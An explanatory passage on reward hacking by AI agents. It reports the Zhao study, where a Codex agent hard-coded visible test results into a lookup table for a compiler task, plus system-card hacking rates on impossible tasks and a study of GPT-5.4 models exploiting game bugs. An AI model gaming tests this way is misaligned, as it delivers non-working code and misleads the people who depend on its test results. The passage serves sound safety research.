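Zhao and colleagues inspected some of the programs and found that most failures were of this kind. In a database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query. Each piece worked on its own, but the pieces could not pass information to one another. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate hacking. Deliberate exploits were rare, and the weaker models differed from the stronger ones in producing fewer sound programs and more with features that didn't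 work together.

The most blatant exploit came from a strong model. OpenAI's Codex agent was asked to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run). It used an existing compiler to work out the results of the visible tests in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search software selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

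That episode fits the idea that selection favors exploits when honest attempts score too low. Like training, the search software favored whatever scored best, though it did not train the model. Writing a real compiler was so hard that even a strong model's honest attempt scored well below the table.

A further experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps separate lack of skill from lack of incentive. They added tests of combined features to the visible set, which gave agents a reason to make the features work together. In the database task, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could have done better before but had no incentive to. In the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and in several others it hardly changed. They think the combinations in those tasks were simply hard to get right.

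The gap also tended to grow with program length, by about 27 points at the 90th percentile for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. But program length explained only about a fifth of the variation, and longer programs leave more room for ordinary mistakes as well as exploits.

### Comparing released models

Developers test their own models for reward hacking and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A small and a large model from one developer are likely more alike than models from different companies, but they usually differ in more than size.

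*Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives hacking rates for that model and for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models faced programming problems and computer-use tasks that were impossible to complete honestly:

| Task | Instruction against hacking | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Programming | Yes | 20.0% | 37.5% |
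| Computer use | No | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Computer use | Yes | 3.8% | 31.6% |

Mythos Preview is the more capable of the two models, and it hacked less. Greater skill at the task can't be the reason, because no model can honestly complete an impossible task. Mythos Preview should also be at least as good at finding exploits. Differences in training are a more likely explanation, especially since it responded much better to the instruction. It is also newer, and Anthropic does not publish parameter counts for either model.

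Results on broader tests of misaligned behavior don't follow a simple order of capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model does worse than recent, more capable models in the Opus and Mythos classes. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks that model slightly behind Opus 5 and ahead of both Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Opus 5, from the middle of the three classes, therefore did best of the four models.

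A small model can also do well if it is new. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports that Haiku 4.5, from the company's smallest class of models, compared favorably with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 on many measures. All these comparisons cover many kinds of behavior, such as deceiving users and helping with misuse, so they are only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

Roth and colleagues provide a closer comparison by measuring hacking rates for GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on the same games. Across four kinds of planted exploit, the rates averaged 8.5% for the larger model and 10.0% for the smaller. In the games with a hidden solution, the smaller model won only 34% and the larger one 60%. Neither ever read the solution, so a low chance of honest success was not enough to make the smaller model look for it.

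All of the smaller model's hacks involved bugs in the games' code. It used a bug in 10 of the 25 runs where one was available (40%), and the larger model did so in 7 of 25 (28%), a difference of three runs. Some of the smaller model's hacks could also have been accidents. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the bug lets a player put a large disk on a smaller one, which a model that has lost track of the rules might do by mistake.
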